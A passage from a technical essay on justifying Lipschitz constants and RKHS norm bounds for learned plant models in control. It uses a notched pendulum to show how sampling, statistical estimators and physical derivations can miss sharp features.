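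If a function lies outside the space, the norms of its interpolants grow without bound over an infinite sequence of sample sets. Wenzel and colleagues write that this growth makes such a function easy to detect, but it may not appear in a finite number of samples. For the notched pendulum, the growth starts only when samples reach the notch. Rapid growth over a few sample sets could also come from a function that belongs to the space and has a very large norm.

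Checking the error bound at new points does not confirm B either. In one experiment, Wenzel and colleagues estimate that a controller for a chemical reactor has norm 45.96. They interpolate the controller from 50 random points and find no violation of the bound 45.96·P(x) on a 100-by-100 grid, which they take as evidence that the estimate is reliable. However, the bound can hold everywhere with a constant far below the true norm. When the pendulum's gravity term is interpolated from eight evenly spaced angles, 0.03·P(θ) covers the error at every angle, although the term's norm is 15.2. The interpolant's own norm would immediately refute B = 0.03, so checking errors is a much weaker test here.

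### What held-out tests do give

Random testing can instead give evidence that violations are rare, and it needs no smoothness assumption. Suppose the engineer fixes g and ε, then draws n new states independently from some distribution over D, and the bound holds at all of them. If the states that violate the bound had a total probability of 0.1 per cent or more, the chance of this result would be at most 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. About 3,000 tests without a violation therefore support, at 95 per cent confidence, the claim that a state drawn from the same distribution has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of violating the bound.

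Random sampling is useful here. The notch takes up 1.3 per cent of the angles, so 234 random states have a 95 per cent chance of including one inside it. The grid of 127 angles by 41 velocities missed the notch's effect with 5,207 samples. Smaller regions need proportionally more tests, and shrinking the region from 0.1 per cent to one in a million raises the number to about three million.

The percentage refers to the distribution that the engineer sampled from, and machines do not visit their states evenly. A notch 0.006 radians wide at the bottom would cover less than 0.1 per cent of the angles, but an idle pendulum would stay in it all the time. The draws must also be independent. Three thousand consecutive readings from a few swings provide much less information than 3,000 separate draws, because neighbouring readings are nearly the same state.

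Most important for a worst-case bound, the tests put no limit on the size of the error in the remaining 0.1 per cent. They also don't limit the average error over the sampling distribution, since an error of size M in that region could add almost 0.001M to the average, and M has no limit. Bahadur and Savage proved the general result that no useful confidence interval for a mean exists without some restriction on the distribution, as Romano and Wolf (2000) recall in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*. An engineer who knows a physical limit on the acceleration can bound the average error, but that limit is a further assumption.

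### Confidence bands cannot adapt to unknown smoothness

Statisticians who work with noisy data faced the same problem when they tried to build confidence bands that adapt to a function without the user specifying how smooth it is. Such bands should be narrow for a smooth function and wide for a rough one. Statisticians call a band honest if, from some sample size onwards, it achieves its stated coverage for every function in the class at once.

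In *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, Low (1997) proved that an honest interval for a function's value at a single point cannot adapt in this way. The main example is a probability density estimated from n independent draws, but the same analysis covers regression, where each reading is a function value plus noise. The user allows for every function whose kth derivative is at most M in absolute value. Low then adds a bump whose height shrinks as n^(−k/(2k+1)) and width as n^(−1/(2k+1)).

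In regression, the number of readings under the bump is proportional to n times its width, and the evidence in each reading is proportional to the square of its height. The total evidence is therefore proportional to

n · n^(−1/(2k+1)) · n^(−2k/(2k+1)) = 1.

It stays the same however large n becomes. If the bump starts small enough, no amount of data reliably reveals it, so an honest interval must be long enough to allow for functions with and without it.

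For k = 1, the Lipschitz case, the interval's length shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many readings, even if the function is infinitely differentiable. The interval also cannot adapt to an unknown constant. Low derives a minimum expected length proportional to (M − m)^(1/3), where M is the steepest slope the interval must cover and m is the function's true maximum slope. If an engineer wants coverage for slopes up to 1,000 and the true maximum is 10, this factor is 9.97, compared with 10 for a flat function, so the plant's gentle slope allows almost no reduction in length.

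This is surprising because estimators can adapt to unknown smoothness. *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) describes methods whose error shrinks at the best possible rate for both smooth and rough functions, without requiring the user to know which kind applies. But a user of such a method may have an excellent model and no honest way to state its accuracy. Any confidence band for a whole density that is honest over the rougher class is too wide on the smoother class, by a factor that grows without limit as data accumulate.

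Hoffmann and Nickl also show that an honest adaptive band exists if and only if the user excludes a wide enough zone of rough functions around the smooth ones. The functions in this zone are so close to a smooth one that no statistical test can separate them. *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (2012) extends the result to noisy readings at fixed inputs, which is closer to how a plant is sampled. For the pendulum, the exclusion would require that there are no notches too slight to detect, which is again an assumption about the plant.

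Hoffmann and Nickl construct a confidence band that shrinks at the best rate and, with enough data, reaches its stated coverage for each function. They call it "dishonest" because the amount of data needed depends on the function. A notched pendulum may need far more data than a smooth one before its band can be trusted. An engineer would have to know which pendulum they had to tell whether they had enough data, and with that knowledge they would not need the theorem. Results that guarantee convergence as the data grow to infinity call for the same caution when applied to a fixed data set.

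All of these theorems assume a known outer class of functions. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* notes that there is usually no non-trivial band for arbitrary functions. A restriction on shape can replace a constant, however. Low mentions that honest intervals can adapt to an unknown degree of smoothness (up to the Lipschitz case) if the function only rises or only falls. With exact samples, this works because a function that only falls between two samples stays between their values, whatever its Lipschitz constant, so it cannot have a bump that rises above both. But the samples cannot confirm that the function only falls, and the notched pendulum's acceleration does not only fall between θ = −0.05 and θ = 0.05.

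### The objection that all science extrapolates

One objection is that this standard would rule out all empirical knowledge. Nobody has measured gravity at every point in a laboratory, yet nobody worries about a bump between the measurements. Hoffmann and Nickl make the objection precise. Under natural probability distributions over rough functions, the functions for which adaptive bands fail have vanishingly small probability, and Hoffmann and Nickl suggest that excluding them may be sensible.

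Thousands of readings consistent with a small L_f are good evidence that L_f is small, and an engineer should not ignore them, but they do not prove it. "If L_f is at most 10, the error is at most 1.41" is a theorem, but its condition is a hypothesis about a machine, which may be very well supported and still turn out to be false. A certificate that states the error bound without the condition treats the hypothesis as proved. Estimating L_f from data does not remove the condition because, as Murali, Rojas and Baumann (2026) observe in *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions*, the estimation methods also rest on an assumption about the regularity of the unknown function.

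Arguments from probability are also weaker for machines than for random functions, because designers deliberately add features such as detents, end stops, clutches and relief valves. A drawing of the pivot would show its detent notch, which 5,207 readings missed.

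## Deriving the constant from physical knowledge

Physical knowledge of a machine, such as a drawing of its pivot, applies between the sampled points as well as at them. An engineer can derive a Lipschitz constant from it before measuring the plant. To do so, the engineer writes down the known equations, gives every uncertain parameter an interval, bounds the partial derivatives over D, and lists the effects that the equations leave out.

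### From equations to a constant

Suppose the engineer knows the form of the pendulum's equation, but knows only that l lies between 0.9 and 1.1 metres and c between 0 and 0.5. The partial derivatives of the acceleration are

∂a/∂θ = −(9.81/l) cos θ and ∂a/∂ω = −c.

Interval arithmetic bounds such expressions by calculating with ranges instead of numbers. The sum of [p, q] and [r, s] is [p + r, q + s], and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of pr, ps, qr and qs. Here 9.81/l lies in [8.91, 10.90]. Over the whole circle cos θ lies in [−1, 1], so the derivative with respect to the angle lies in [−10.90, 10.90], and the derivative with respect to the velocity lies in [−0.5, 0]. The gradient's length is therefore at most √(10.90² + 0.5²), so L_f = 10.92 is valid for every pendulum in the family. The value of 10 used for a one-metre rod would be too small for a rod shorter than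 about 0.98 metres.

Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues (2020), in *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems*, state the general requirement that the computed interval contain every value the function takes on the input interval. It may also contain others. Interval arithmetic often gives too wide a range when a variable occurs twice, because it ignores that both occurrences have the same value. For x² − x on [0, 1], it returns [−1, 1], although the true range is [−0.25, 0]. Treating the two halves of [0, 1] separately narrows the result to [−0.75, 0.5], and using more pieces narrows it further.

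Splitting D also produces local constants. Within half a radian of the hanging position, the pendulum's angle derivative lies between −10.90 and −7.82. Within a quarter of a radian of horizontal, it lies between −2.70 and 2.70.

The parameter intervals must contain the true values. A tape measure with a known tolerance gives such an interval for the length l. A 95 per cent confidence interval from a fit can miss the true value, and its 5 per cent failure rate carries over to the error bound.

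The constant also depends on how the engineer measures distance in D. Jin and colleagues allow several choices. If the distance between two states is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate, the pendulum's constant is the largest single derivative, 10.90. If the distance is the largest of those differences, the constant is the sum of the bounds on the derivatives, 11.40. Both choices make the envelopes piecewise linear, which simplifies the optimisation problem they solve to test a new trajectory. A constant derived for one distance is not generally valid with a fill distance measured in another.

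To find the constant for a one-step map, the engineer starts from the pendulum's full vector field, (ω, a), which also has a constant L of 10.92. Grönwall's inequality implies that two trajectories that start a distance d apart are at most e^(LΔt)·d apart after Δt seconds. The map for a step of 0.01 seconds therefore has a constant of about 1.12. The bound requires L to hold at every state the trajectories pass through during the step, which is true here because 10.92 is valid even outside D.

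### Effects missing from the equations

The calculation covers only the terms in the formula. The notch in the pivot adds a slope of up to 1,571 per radian, but the equation above omits it and still gives 10.92. The engineer therefore has to work out, from the drawings and the machine itself, what force each part exerts and how quickly that force changes. The drawing of a detent specifies the spring and the width of the notch, which together determine the slope. Adding the slope limits of all the effects gives a valid constant for their sum.

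Sometimes the engineer knows how large an effect can be but not how steep. If its size never exceeds δ, it can differ by at most 2δ between a state and the nearest sample. The error bound becomes

ε = e + (L_f + L_g)h + 2δ,

where L_f now covers only the other terms. A bearing whose roughness changes the acceleration by at most 0.05 adds 0.1 to the bound, whatever its slope. The same allowance covers weak dry friction, which has no finite constant. For the notch, however, δ is 20, and an extra 40 would make the bound useless.

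Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest detailed simulations as another source of Lipschitz constants. Running a simulator at many states and taking the steepest slope gives only a lower bound, as it does with the real machine. Interval arithmetic on the simulator's equations gives an upper bound for the simulator, but that bound doesn't account for effects the simulator omits.

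### Learning only what the physics leaves out

Most of the constant of 10.92 comes from gravity, which the engineer already understands. Milanese and Novara's method of fitting only the residual of a physical model takes advantage of this. Take the middle of each coefficient's interval, so that the physical model is

f_a = −9.909 sin θ − 0.25ω.

The residual f − f_a then has a sine coefficient of at most 0.991 in size and a velocity coefficient of at most 0.25. Its Lipschitz constant is below 1.03, less than a tenth of the plant's.

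If a network g_r learns the residual, the complete model is f_a + g_r. Its error is (f − f_a) − g_r, so

ε = e + (L_r + L_(g_r))h,

where L_r is the residual's constant. The slope of f_a no longer appears.

The engineer has to guarantee that the slope of f_a is within L_r of the plant's slope everywhere on D. The values of f_a matter much less. If they were all 5 too high, the residual would contain a constant offset, which doesn't affect its slope. But if f_a were wrong by 0.01 sin 1000θ, its values would be off by at most 0.01, while the residual's slope would reach 10.

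A smaller constant also leaves less room for omissions. Suppose a cable pulls on the rod near the horizontal position and adds a slope of 5 per radian there. Gravity contributes almost no slope at that angle, so L_f = 10.92 still holds for the plant, but L_r = 1.03 no longer holds for the residual.

Noise in the measured state partly undoes the benefit of subtracting the known terms. Djeumou and colleagues subtract these terms from each measured rate of change, which requires evaluating f_a at the measured state. If the angle sensor is wrong by up to 0.01 radians, the subtracted value is wrong by up to 0.099. This error scales with the slope of f_a and enters the residual as noise. The envelopes of Jin and colleagues similarly widen by L times the largest error in the measured state.

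### Actuator limits, couplings and constraints

Djeumou and colleagues use the term "side information" for knowledge that narrows the possible dynamics without fixing them. They write the plant as ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u, where u is the control input, and assume a separate Lipschitz constant for every entry of f and G. For a given input, the constant of output k is at most

L_(f,k) + Σ L_(G,kj)|uⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the inputs j. Limits on the actuators therefore limit the plant's constant.

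One of their examples is a unicycle moving at speed v in the direction θ, so its position changes at the rates v cos θ and v sin θ. With a top speed of 3 and assumed constants of 1.1 for the cosine and sine, the formula gives 4.69 for the whole vector field, whereas the true constant is 3. Halving the top speed would lower the computed constant to 2.37. The computed constant also limits the time step of one of their methods for enclosing the reachable states, here to 0.123 seconds.

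Knowing which variables the dynamics depend on can reduce the number of dimensions to sample. The unicycle's motion depends on its heading but not its position, so every derivative with respect to position is zero and the engineer needs to sample only headings. This would not hold if part of the floor were slippery. In the unicycle simulations, the computed reachable sets shrink as more such knowledge is added.

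Other side information can be a range for the plant's values, which truncates the envelopes, or the sign of a derivative, which removes half of its interval. Constraints between state variables are also useful. If p and q are the horizontal and vertical positions of the pendulum's bob relative to the pivot, then p² + q² = l² at all times. Differentiating gives

pṗ + qq̇ = 0,

so the bob always moves at right angles to the rod, and software can discard any candidate dynamics that violate this.

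Djeumou and colleagues state this rule for inequalities, where it fails. They conclude that if a quantity is never negative, its rate of change is never negative either. The height of a falling ball above the floor is a counterexample, because it is never negative but it decreases. The rule holds for equalities such as the one above.

The paper gives the equations of its simulated plants, so a reader can check the assumed constants. The constants for the unicycle and the quadrotor are all large enough. For example, the quadrotor has a mass of 1.25, so the term sin φ/1.25 has a slope of at most 0.8, which is below the assumed constant of 0.9.

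The damaged aircraft is less straightforward because one of its equations contains the term 0.15 sin(x₁)x₂, where x₂ is the vertical speed. The slope of this term with respect to x₁ grows with x₂, so the assumed constant of 4 is valid only while the vertical speed stays below about 26 in the model's units. When an equation multiplies states together, the engineer has to fix D before computing a constant.

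### Turning physical limits into an RKHS norm

No comparable procedure exists for B. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Some formulas use the function's exact values at finitely many points, but when computed they give only lower bounds. Others express the norm as a weighted sum of squared coefficients or a weighted integral over frequencies. They show why rapid oscillation makes the norm large, but an engineer does not usually know the coefficients or frequency content of an unknown function.

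Choosing a very large B for safety may make the error band too wide to use, and Fiedler and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a cautious value. Jang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees*, write that finding a reliable bound that is not too conservative "remains an open problem". Their theorem assumes that such a bound is known.

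There is a simple case in which physical limits do give B. Take the kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|/γ) on an interval [a, b]. Its squared norm is

‖f‖² = ½(f(a)² + f(b)²) + ½∫(γf′² + f²/γ)dx.

To verify this, it is enough to check the reproducing property. The corresponding inner product of f and g is

½(f(a)g(a) + f(b)g(b)) + ½∫(γf′g′ + fg/γ)dx.

Let g be the kernel centred at x. To the left of x, g′ = g/γ, so the integrand is the derivative of fg and the integral is f(x) − f(a)g(a). To the right, g′ = −g/γ, and the integral is f(x) − f(b)g(b). Half the sum of these integrals, plus the endpoint terms, equals f(x), as required. A space of functions has only one kernel with this property, so the formula is correct.

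Jorgensen, Pedersen and Tian study this kernel with γ = 1 in *Extensions of Positive Definite Functions* (2015). Their norm also includes a contribution from the two end points. *Convergence Types and Rates in Generic Karhunen-Loève Expansions* (2014) identifies the space as the functions with a square-integrable first derivative.

Now suppose that physics limits the size of f to F and its slope to L. On an interval of length W, the formula gives

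B² = F² + ½W(γL² + F²/γ).

For the pendulum's gravity term with a rod of at least 0.9 metres, F and L are both 10.9 and W is 2π, so γ = 1 gives B = 29.5. The exact norm for a one-metre rod is 9.81√π, or about 17.4, so B is a valid bound and not very loose. Even the notched pendulum belongs to this space, with a norm of about 223.

The resulting error bound is much weaker than the Lipschitz bound, so an engineer who knows L should use it directly. Midway between two samples that are 2h apart, the power function is √tanh(h/γ), which shrinks only as the square root of h. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 270,000 sampled angles with P(x)B, compared with about 340 with the Lipschitz envelopes for L = 10.9. A bound on the norm limits only the total squared slope over the interval, so a plant can satisfy it and still be far steeper than 10.9 over short distances.

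Smoother kernels give bounds that shrink faster, but their norms contain higher derivatives. *On the relationship between multivariate splines and infinitely-wide neural networks* (2023) describes a family of one-dimensional kernels indexed by α = 0, 1, 2, …. Their squared norms are equivalent to a weighted sum of two integrals, one of f² and one of the square of f's derivative of order α + 1. With α = 1, a limit on slope is no longer enough. The engineer needs a limit on curvature, which again excludes the rubber stop.

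The number of derivatives required also grows with the dimension. For a Matérn kernel of order α in d dimensions, *Convergence Types and Rates in Generic Karhunen-Loève Expansions* gives the smoothness of the space as α + d/2 derivatives. The exponential kernel is the Matérn kernel with α = ½, so it requires one derivative in one dimension and three and a half in six. In six dimensions, limits on all derivatives up to the fourth would be enough.

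In three dimensions, a limit on total squared slope does not exclude narrow bumps, and the same problem arises with higher derivatives in higher dimensions. In d dimensions, a bump of fixed height and radius r has a total squared mth derivative proportional to r^(d−2m), which approaches zero as the bump narrows if 2m < d. A norm that limits function values must therefore involve higher-order derivatives as d increases.

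An engineer who has the complete formula can still compute B for a smooth kernel. With the periodic kernel from the earlier example, the gravity term has norm at most 10.9√2.40, or about 16.9, for every rod in the allowed range. But if the length of the rod is the only unknown, estimating it is easier than learning a function. The engineer needs the RKHS premise for forces that have no formula, and it is hard to see where a limit on their fourth derivatives would come from. The conclusion of Fiedler and colleagues therefore holds in practice for most of the problems where B would be useful.

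### From a norm bound to a Lipschitz constant

Going from B to a Lipschitz constant is easier. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, collects the known results and adds new ones. The starting point is the inequality used earlier for the mesh allowance,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

The square root acts as a distance defined by the kernel, and B is always a valid Lipschitz constant for that distance. For some kernels, including the squared-exponential, the function is also Lipschitz in the ordinary distance. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale γ, the earlier constant √2·B becomes √2·B/γ.

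For the exponential kernel, the square root is at most √(2|x − x′|/γ), which gives only Hölder continuity with exponent ½. A bound on the norm cannot give a Lipschitz constant for this kernel, because on the interval from 0 to 1 with γ = 1, the function x^0.75 has a norm of 1.12 but an infinite slope at zero.

Fiedler proves the general version. If the kernel itself has Lipschitz constant L_k in each argument, functions in its space satisfy

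|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ √(2L_k)·‖f‖·√‖x − x′‖.

A corollary in the paper omits the factor ‖f‖, which anyone using it must restore.

Some kernels guarantee Lipschitz functions. Suppose the kernel is an average of products φ(x)φ(x′), where every φ has Lipschitz constant at most C. The squared kernel distance is then the average of (φ(x) − φ(x′))², which is at most C²‖x − x′‖². Every function with norm at most B therefore has Lipschitz constant at most CB.

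Fiedler also states a criterion for kernels that are infinite sums of such products, but it requires only a common bound on the Lipschitz constants of the terms, which is not enough. For example, the functions sin(πx)/1, sin(2πx)/2, sin(3πx)/3 and so on all have Lipschitz constant π on [0, 1], but the space they generate contains x^0.75 − x, whose slope at zero is infinite. Requiring the squares of the constants to have a finite sum is sufficient.

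The reverse conversion, from a Lipschitz constant L to a norm bound B, fails for smooth kernels. The function sin(8θ)/8 has Lipschitz constant 1, but its norm under the pendulum's periodic kernel is about 460. For sin(nθ)/n, the constant stays at 1 while the norm grows without limit as n increases, so no value of L, however small, implies a value of B for this kernel.

Converting B to L also loses information, as the factor of two in the earlier pendulum example showed. Fiedler leaves open how loose such constants are in general. An engineer who has justified B and L separately can compute an error interval from each and keep the intersection.

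## Estimating the constant from samples

If the constant cannot be derived from physics, as is usually the case for B, the engineer can try to estimate it from samples. Samples alone give only a lower bound, such as the steepest slope between two of them or the norm of the interpolant. Every estimator adds a margin to that bound, and the margin relies on an assumption about the plant.

### Scaling up the steepest slope

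The simplest rule, usually associated with Strongin's work on global optimisation, multiplies the steepest sampled slope by a safety factor r greater than 1. This assumes that L_f is at most r times that slope, and whether it is depends on the sample locations as well as the plant. With the pendulum sampled at five evenly spaced angles from −π to π, the steepest slope is 6.25. A factor of 1.5 raises this to 9.37, which is still below the true 9.81. With 64 angles, a factor of 1.001 is enough. If the pivot has the notch, which those 64 angles miss, the factor would have to be 161.

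In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) reject Strongin's estimates as "provably unreliable", even for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant. Noise causes the opposite error, an overestimate. If each reading can be wrong by 0.1, two readings of a flat function taken 0.01 apart can show a slope of 20, which the safety factor then multiplies.

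Calliess and co-authors' lazily adapted rule subtracts a noise allowance from each difference between readings before dividing by the distance between the samples. It sets L to the smallest constant that passes the consistency test and raises it only when a new reading is inconsistent with it. The rule has no safety factor, so its envelopes are too narrow to serve as error bounds. For the pendulum's exact readings of 0 at θ = 0 and −4.703 at θ = 0.5, it gives L = 9.41. Halfway between them, both envelopes equal −2.35, so the interval has zero width and misses the true acceleration of −2.43. The bounds fail in the same way between the steepest pair of samples on any plant, unless the plant follows a straight line there.

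The predictions still improve as data accumulate. With exact samples, the midpoint of the envelopes passes through every sample, and its Lipschitz constant never exceeds L_f. Its error is therefore at most 2L_f·h, which goes to zero as the fill distance h does. Huang and colleagues extend this convergence to bounded random noise in their paper on Lipschitz interpolation. The engineer cannot compute the error bound, because it contains the unknown L_f.

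*Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) instead chooses where to sample next as it estimates the modulus of continuity, which is the largest change in a function between inputs at most a given distance apart. Its sampling rule balances regions that look steep against regions with few samples. The estimate converges to the true value, but this guarantee also applies only in the limit of unlimited data.

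Adaptive sampling cannot permanently skip the flat regions. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, prove that a search for the maximum succeeds on every Lipschitz function only if its samples eventually become dense everywhere. If L is unknown, any such search can miss the maximum by an arbitrarily large amount after any fixed number of evaluations. They add that the narrow spikes behind a related lower bound are of little practical interest. That may be reasonable for tuning a machine-learning system, but detents and end stops are common in machines and can cause similarly abrupt local changes in the dynamics.

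### Fitting a distribution to the slopes

The steepest slopes from repeated random samples may cluster below some maximum value, and a statistical fit can estimate where that maximum lies. Wood and Zhang proposed this for Lipschitz constants, and Knuth and colleagues apply it to L_(f−g). Their algorithm draws a batch of N_L random pairs of inputs and records the steepest slope in the batch. After N_S batches, it fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the N_S recorded slopes. The probability that a batch's steepest slope is at most w is then

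F(w) = exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for w < γ, and 1 for w ≥ γ.

The parameter γ is the upper end of the distribution and serves as the estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The scale α and shape β describe how the slopes are distributed below γ.

The theory comes from the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the maximum of a large random batch, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution, it must belong to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. Knuth and colleagues check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions, and reject it at a significance level of 0.05. If the fit passes, they add a margin for statistical error:

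L̂ = γ̂ + Φ⁻¹(ρ)ξ,

where γ̂ is the fitted upper end, ξ is its standard error, Φ is the standard normal distribution function and ρ is the desired probability that L̂ is large enough. Their planner needs three such constants, so they state an overall probability of ρ³, or about 0.93 for ρ = 0.975.

Knuth and colleagues say that this probability is valid only in the limit as N_L goes to infinity. Using it with a finite batch assumes that the observed slopes already follow the limiting distribution up to its upper endpoint. Passing the test is weak evidence for this, because the test uses only the observed slopes. In six dimensions, a steep region that spans a tenth of each coordinate's range fills a millionth of the domain. Five thousand random pairs contain 10,000 states, so there is a 1 per cent chance that any of them falls in that region. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the sample misses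 the region, and the fitted distribution may still match the observed slopes very well.

The margin also assumes that the error in γ̂ is roughly normal, which standard theory guarantees only for β above 2. For the pendulum's gravity term, sampled in angle alone, β is 1. The slope between two angles a and b near zero falls short of 9.81 by about 9.81(a² + ab + b²)/6. The pairs that fall short by less than some small amount fill an ellipse whose area is proportional to the first power of that amount, so β = 1. The shape parameter β is usually larger in higher dimensions.

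The way Knuth and colleagues choose the domain also makes an underestimate more likely than it would be with a single estimate. They enlarge the balls around the samples, estimate L_(f−g) again and stop as soon as the estimate leaves the planner enough room, so a low estimate is more likely to end the search. Their method requires a deterministic plant, because two different noisy readings at the same input would give an infinite slope.

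Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate L without choosing a family of distributions. They compute slopes ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ between pairs of samples and place a small smooth bump of width b on each one. The average of these bumps is a kernel density estimate of how common each slope is. ("Kernel" here means the bump and has nothing to do with an RKHS.) Their estimate of L is the largest slope at which this density is above a threshold.

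How far the estimate can exceed the steepest observed slope depends on the bump width and the threshold, which the engineer picks. The estimate can also fall below that slope. With 10,000 slopes, normal bumps and b = 0.1, a single outlying slope produces a density of only 0.0004. A threshold of 0.001 would discard it, even if it came from the only pair that landed in a notch. The engineer can prevent this by never accepting a value below the steepest exact slope, but this guarantees only that the estimate is at least that large.

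To claim that the estimate is correct with high probability, Chakrabarty and colleagues also require the region spanned by the data to contain a point where the plant is steepest. For 1.5 sin q, data surrounding q = 0 are enough. An engineer who knows the formula can check this condition, but for an unknown plant it must be assumed.

### How sampled gradients misled the CLEVER score

Researchers have argued over the same kind of estimate for neural networks. The CLEVER score estimates how much an image can change before a classifier assigns it to another class. It samples gradients at random points near the image, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest gradient norms, and uses the distribution's upper endpoint as a local Lipschitz constant. The score is the classifier's margin between the two classes divided by this constant, so a constant that is too low makes the classifier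 look more robust than it is.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructs a simple counterexample. Before an input x reaches the network, round it up to the nearest of c levels per unit:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

With c = 255, the rounded input is nearly the same as the original, and the network's decisions hardly change. But the rounding function is flat between its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero with probability one. CLEVER therefore treats the classifier as a constant function, whose decision no small change to the input could alter.

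A staircase function has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the method arguably was not meant for it. Goodfellow addresses this objection by replacing each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction δ of the step. This makes the constant finite, at about 1/δ times that of the original function, and a random point lands on a ramp with probability δ. For a function of one variable with δ = 10⁻⁷, a sample of about 200,000 gradients has a 2 per cent chance of including one from a ramp, where the slope is ten million times the original.

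Goodfellow objects more broadly that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". CLEVER can fail without any warning, so a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate is wrong.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that the score is meant for people who can inspect the network. They keep the rounding when evaluating the network but compute gradients as if it were absent. In a test on 100 ImageNet photographs, they reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3. The average score for the second most likely class fell from 0.142 to 0.102, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

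This repair works for a network designer who knows where the staircase is. The estimated constant then describes the network without the rounding, but the function in use still has jumps. An engineer working with a plant has neither the internal structure nor a substitute gradient. Weng and colleagues distinguish their setting from one where the user can only query inputs and outputs, which is the engineer's situation. Slopes over longer distances would show the staircase's overall rise, but not how steep its ramps are.

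### Extrapolating the norm of the interpolant

Estimates of B start from the norm of the interpolant, which rises towards the plant's norm as samples become denser. Wenzel and colleagues credit Hashimoto and co-authors with first using this rise to estimate the plant's norm, though without a systematic procedure. In 2023, Tokmak and co-authors assumed that the norm approaches its limit exponentially and extrapolated the curve. Their method requires evenly spaced, noise-free samples and has no statistical guarantee.

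Wenzel and colleagues replace the assumed curve with one from approximation theory. They use kernels of finite smoothness, such as Matérn kernels, and assume that the target function is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires. The norm of the interpolation error then shrinks at least as fast as a power of the fill distance:

‖f − s‖ ≤ C·h^β,

where C and β are positive but unknown. They also prove a converse, so this rate of convergence characterises the extra smoothness exactly. The squared-exponential kernel is outside their method because no equally sharp converse is available for it.

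Algorithm 1 estimates the norm itself. Since ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖², the squared norm of the interpolant should approach that of the function along a power curve. The algorithm interpolates on a sequence of increasingly dense sample sets, then fits

‖s‖² ≈ c₁ − c₁′h^β₁

by least squares and returns √c₁, the value that the curve reaches at h = 0.

Algorithm 2 aims for an upper bound. Each sample set now contains the previous one, and the fill distance shrinks by a fixed factor q at each step. The algorithm computes the norm of the difference between successive interpolants and fits a power curve c₂h^β₂ to these differences. The squared differences then form a geometric series with ratio q^(2β₂), whose sum is known:

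B² = ‖s₀‖² + c₂²h₀^(2β₂) / (1 − q^(2β₂)),

where s₀ and h₀ belong to the first sample set. As a simple example, suppose the squared norms are 16, 18 and 19, and the fitted ratio is ½. The remaining increases would be 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 1, so the estimate is √20, or about 4.47.

Wenzel and colleagues tested both algorithms on functions with up to 513 exact samples in one dimension and 6,561 (81²) in two. The table gives the results for the six one-dimensional functions on the interval from −1 to 1, where the true norms are available. Matérn 0 is the exponential kernel, and the other two kernels are smoother. The function f₁ is (x − 3)e^(x−1) − (x + 3)e^(−x−1) + 4.

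| Function | Matérn 0: True | Alg. 1 | Alg. 2 | Matérn 1: True | Alg. 1 | Alg. 2 | Matérn 2: True | Alg. 1 | Alg. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absolute value of x | 1.52752 | 1.52753 | 1.52757 | ∞ | – | – | ∞ | – | – |
| x² | 1.59164 | 1.59172 | 1.59188 | 3.23006 | 3.23019 | 3.23043 | 3.59165 | 3.59227 | 3.59253 |
| exp(−0.5x) | 1.73553 | 1.73555 | 1.73556 | 1.85326 | 1.85329 | 1.85332 | 1.39097 | 1.39103 | 1.39106 |
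| (x² − 1)² | 1.27491 | 1.27491 | 1.27497 | 2.79682 | 2.79939 | 2.80002 | 7.30122 | 7.30864 | 7.31385 |
| sin 2πx | 4.49880 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 | 21.19207 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 | 64.68946 | 64.73353 | 65.03068 |
| f₁ | 2.25659 | 2.25658 | 2.25777 | 1.83121 | 1.83122 | 1.83122 | 1.06552 | 1.06552 | 1.06552 |

The estimates are accurate. Algorithm 2 overestimates the true norm by at most about half a per cent, and Algorithm 1 falls slightly below it in three of the 16 cases with a finite norm. No true norms are available for the two-dimensional functions, but the two algorithms differ by at most 3.2 per cent on them.

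According to the paper, Algorithm 2 "always provides an upper bound", but, as noted earlier, its estimate for sin 2πx with Matérn 0 is slightly below the true norm. The formula for the exponential kernel's norm in the previous section confirms the true value, √((4π² + 1)/2) = 4.49880. The estimate can fall short because a least-squares curve passes through the middle of the observed differences, so some of them lie above it. A curve above all the observed differences would be more cautious, but it still would not guarantee anything about differences at finer spacings.

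Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms are "to some extent heuristic", since they apply a result about the limit to finitely many samples. This implicitly assumes that the sample sets are already dense enough to show the final trend. For the notched pendulum with the exponential kernel, up to 129 evenly spaced angles give the same readings as for the smooth one. Both algorithms would extrapolate to about 17.4, while the true norm is 223. A set of 513 angles would include a point in this notch, but would still miss a notch about 0.3 times as wide.

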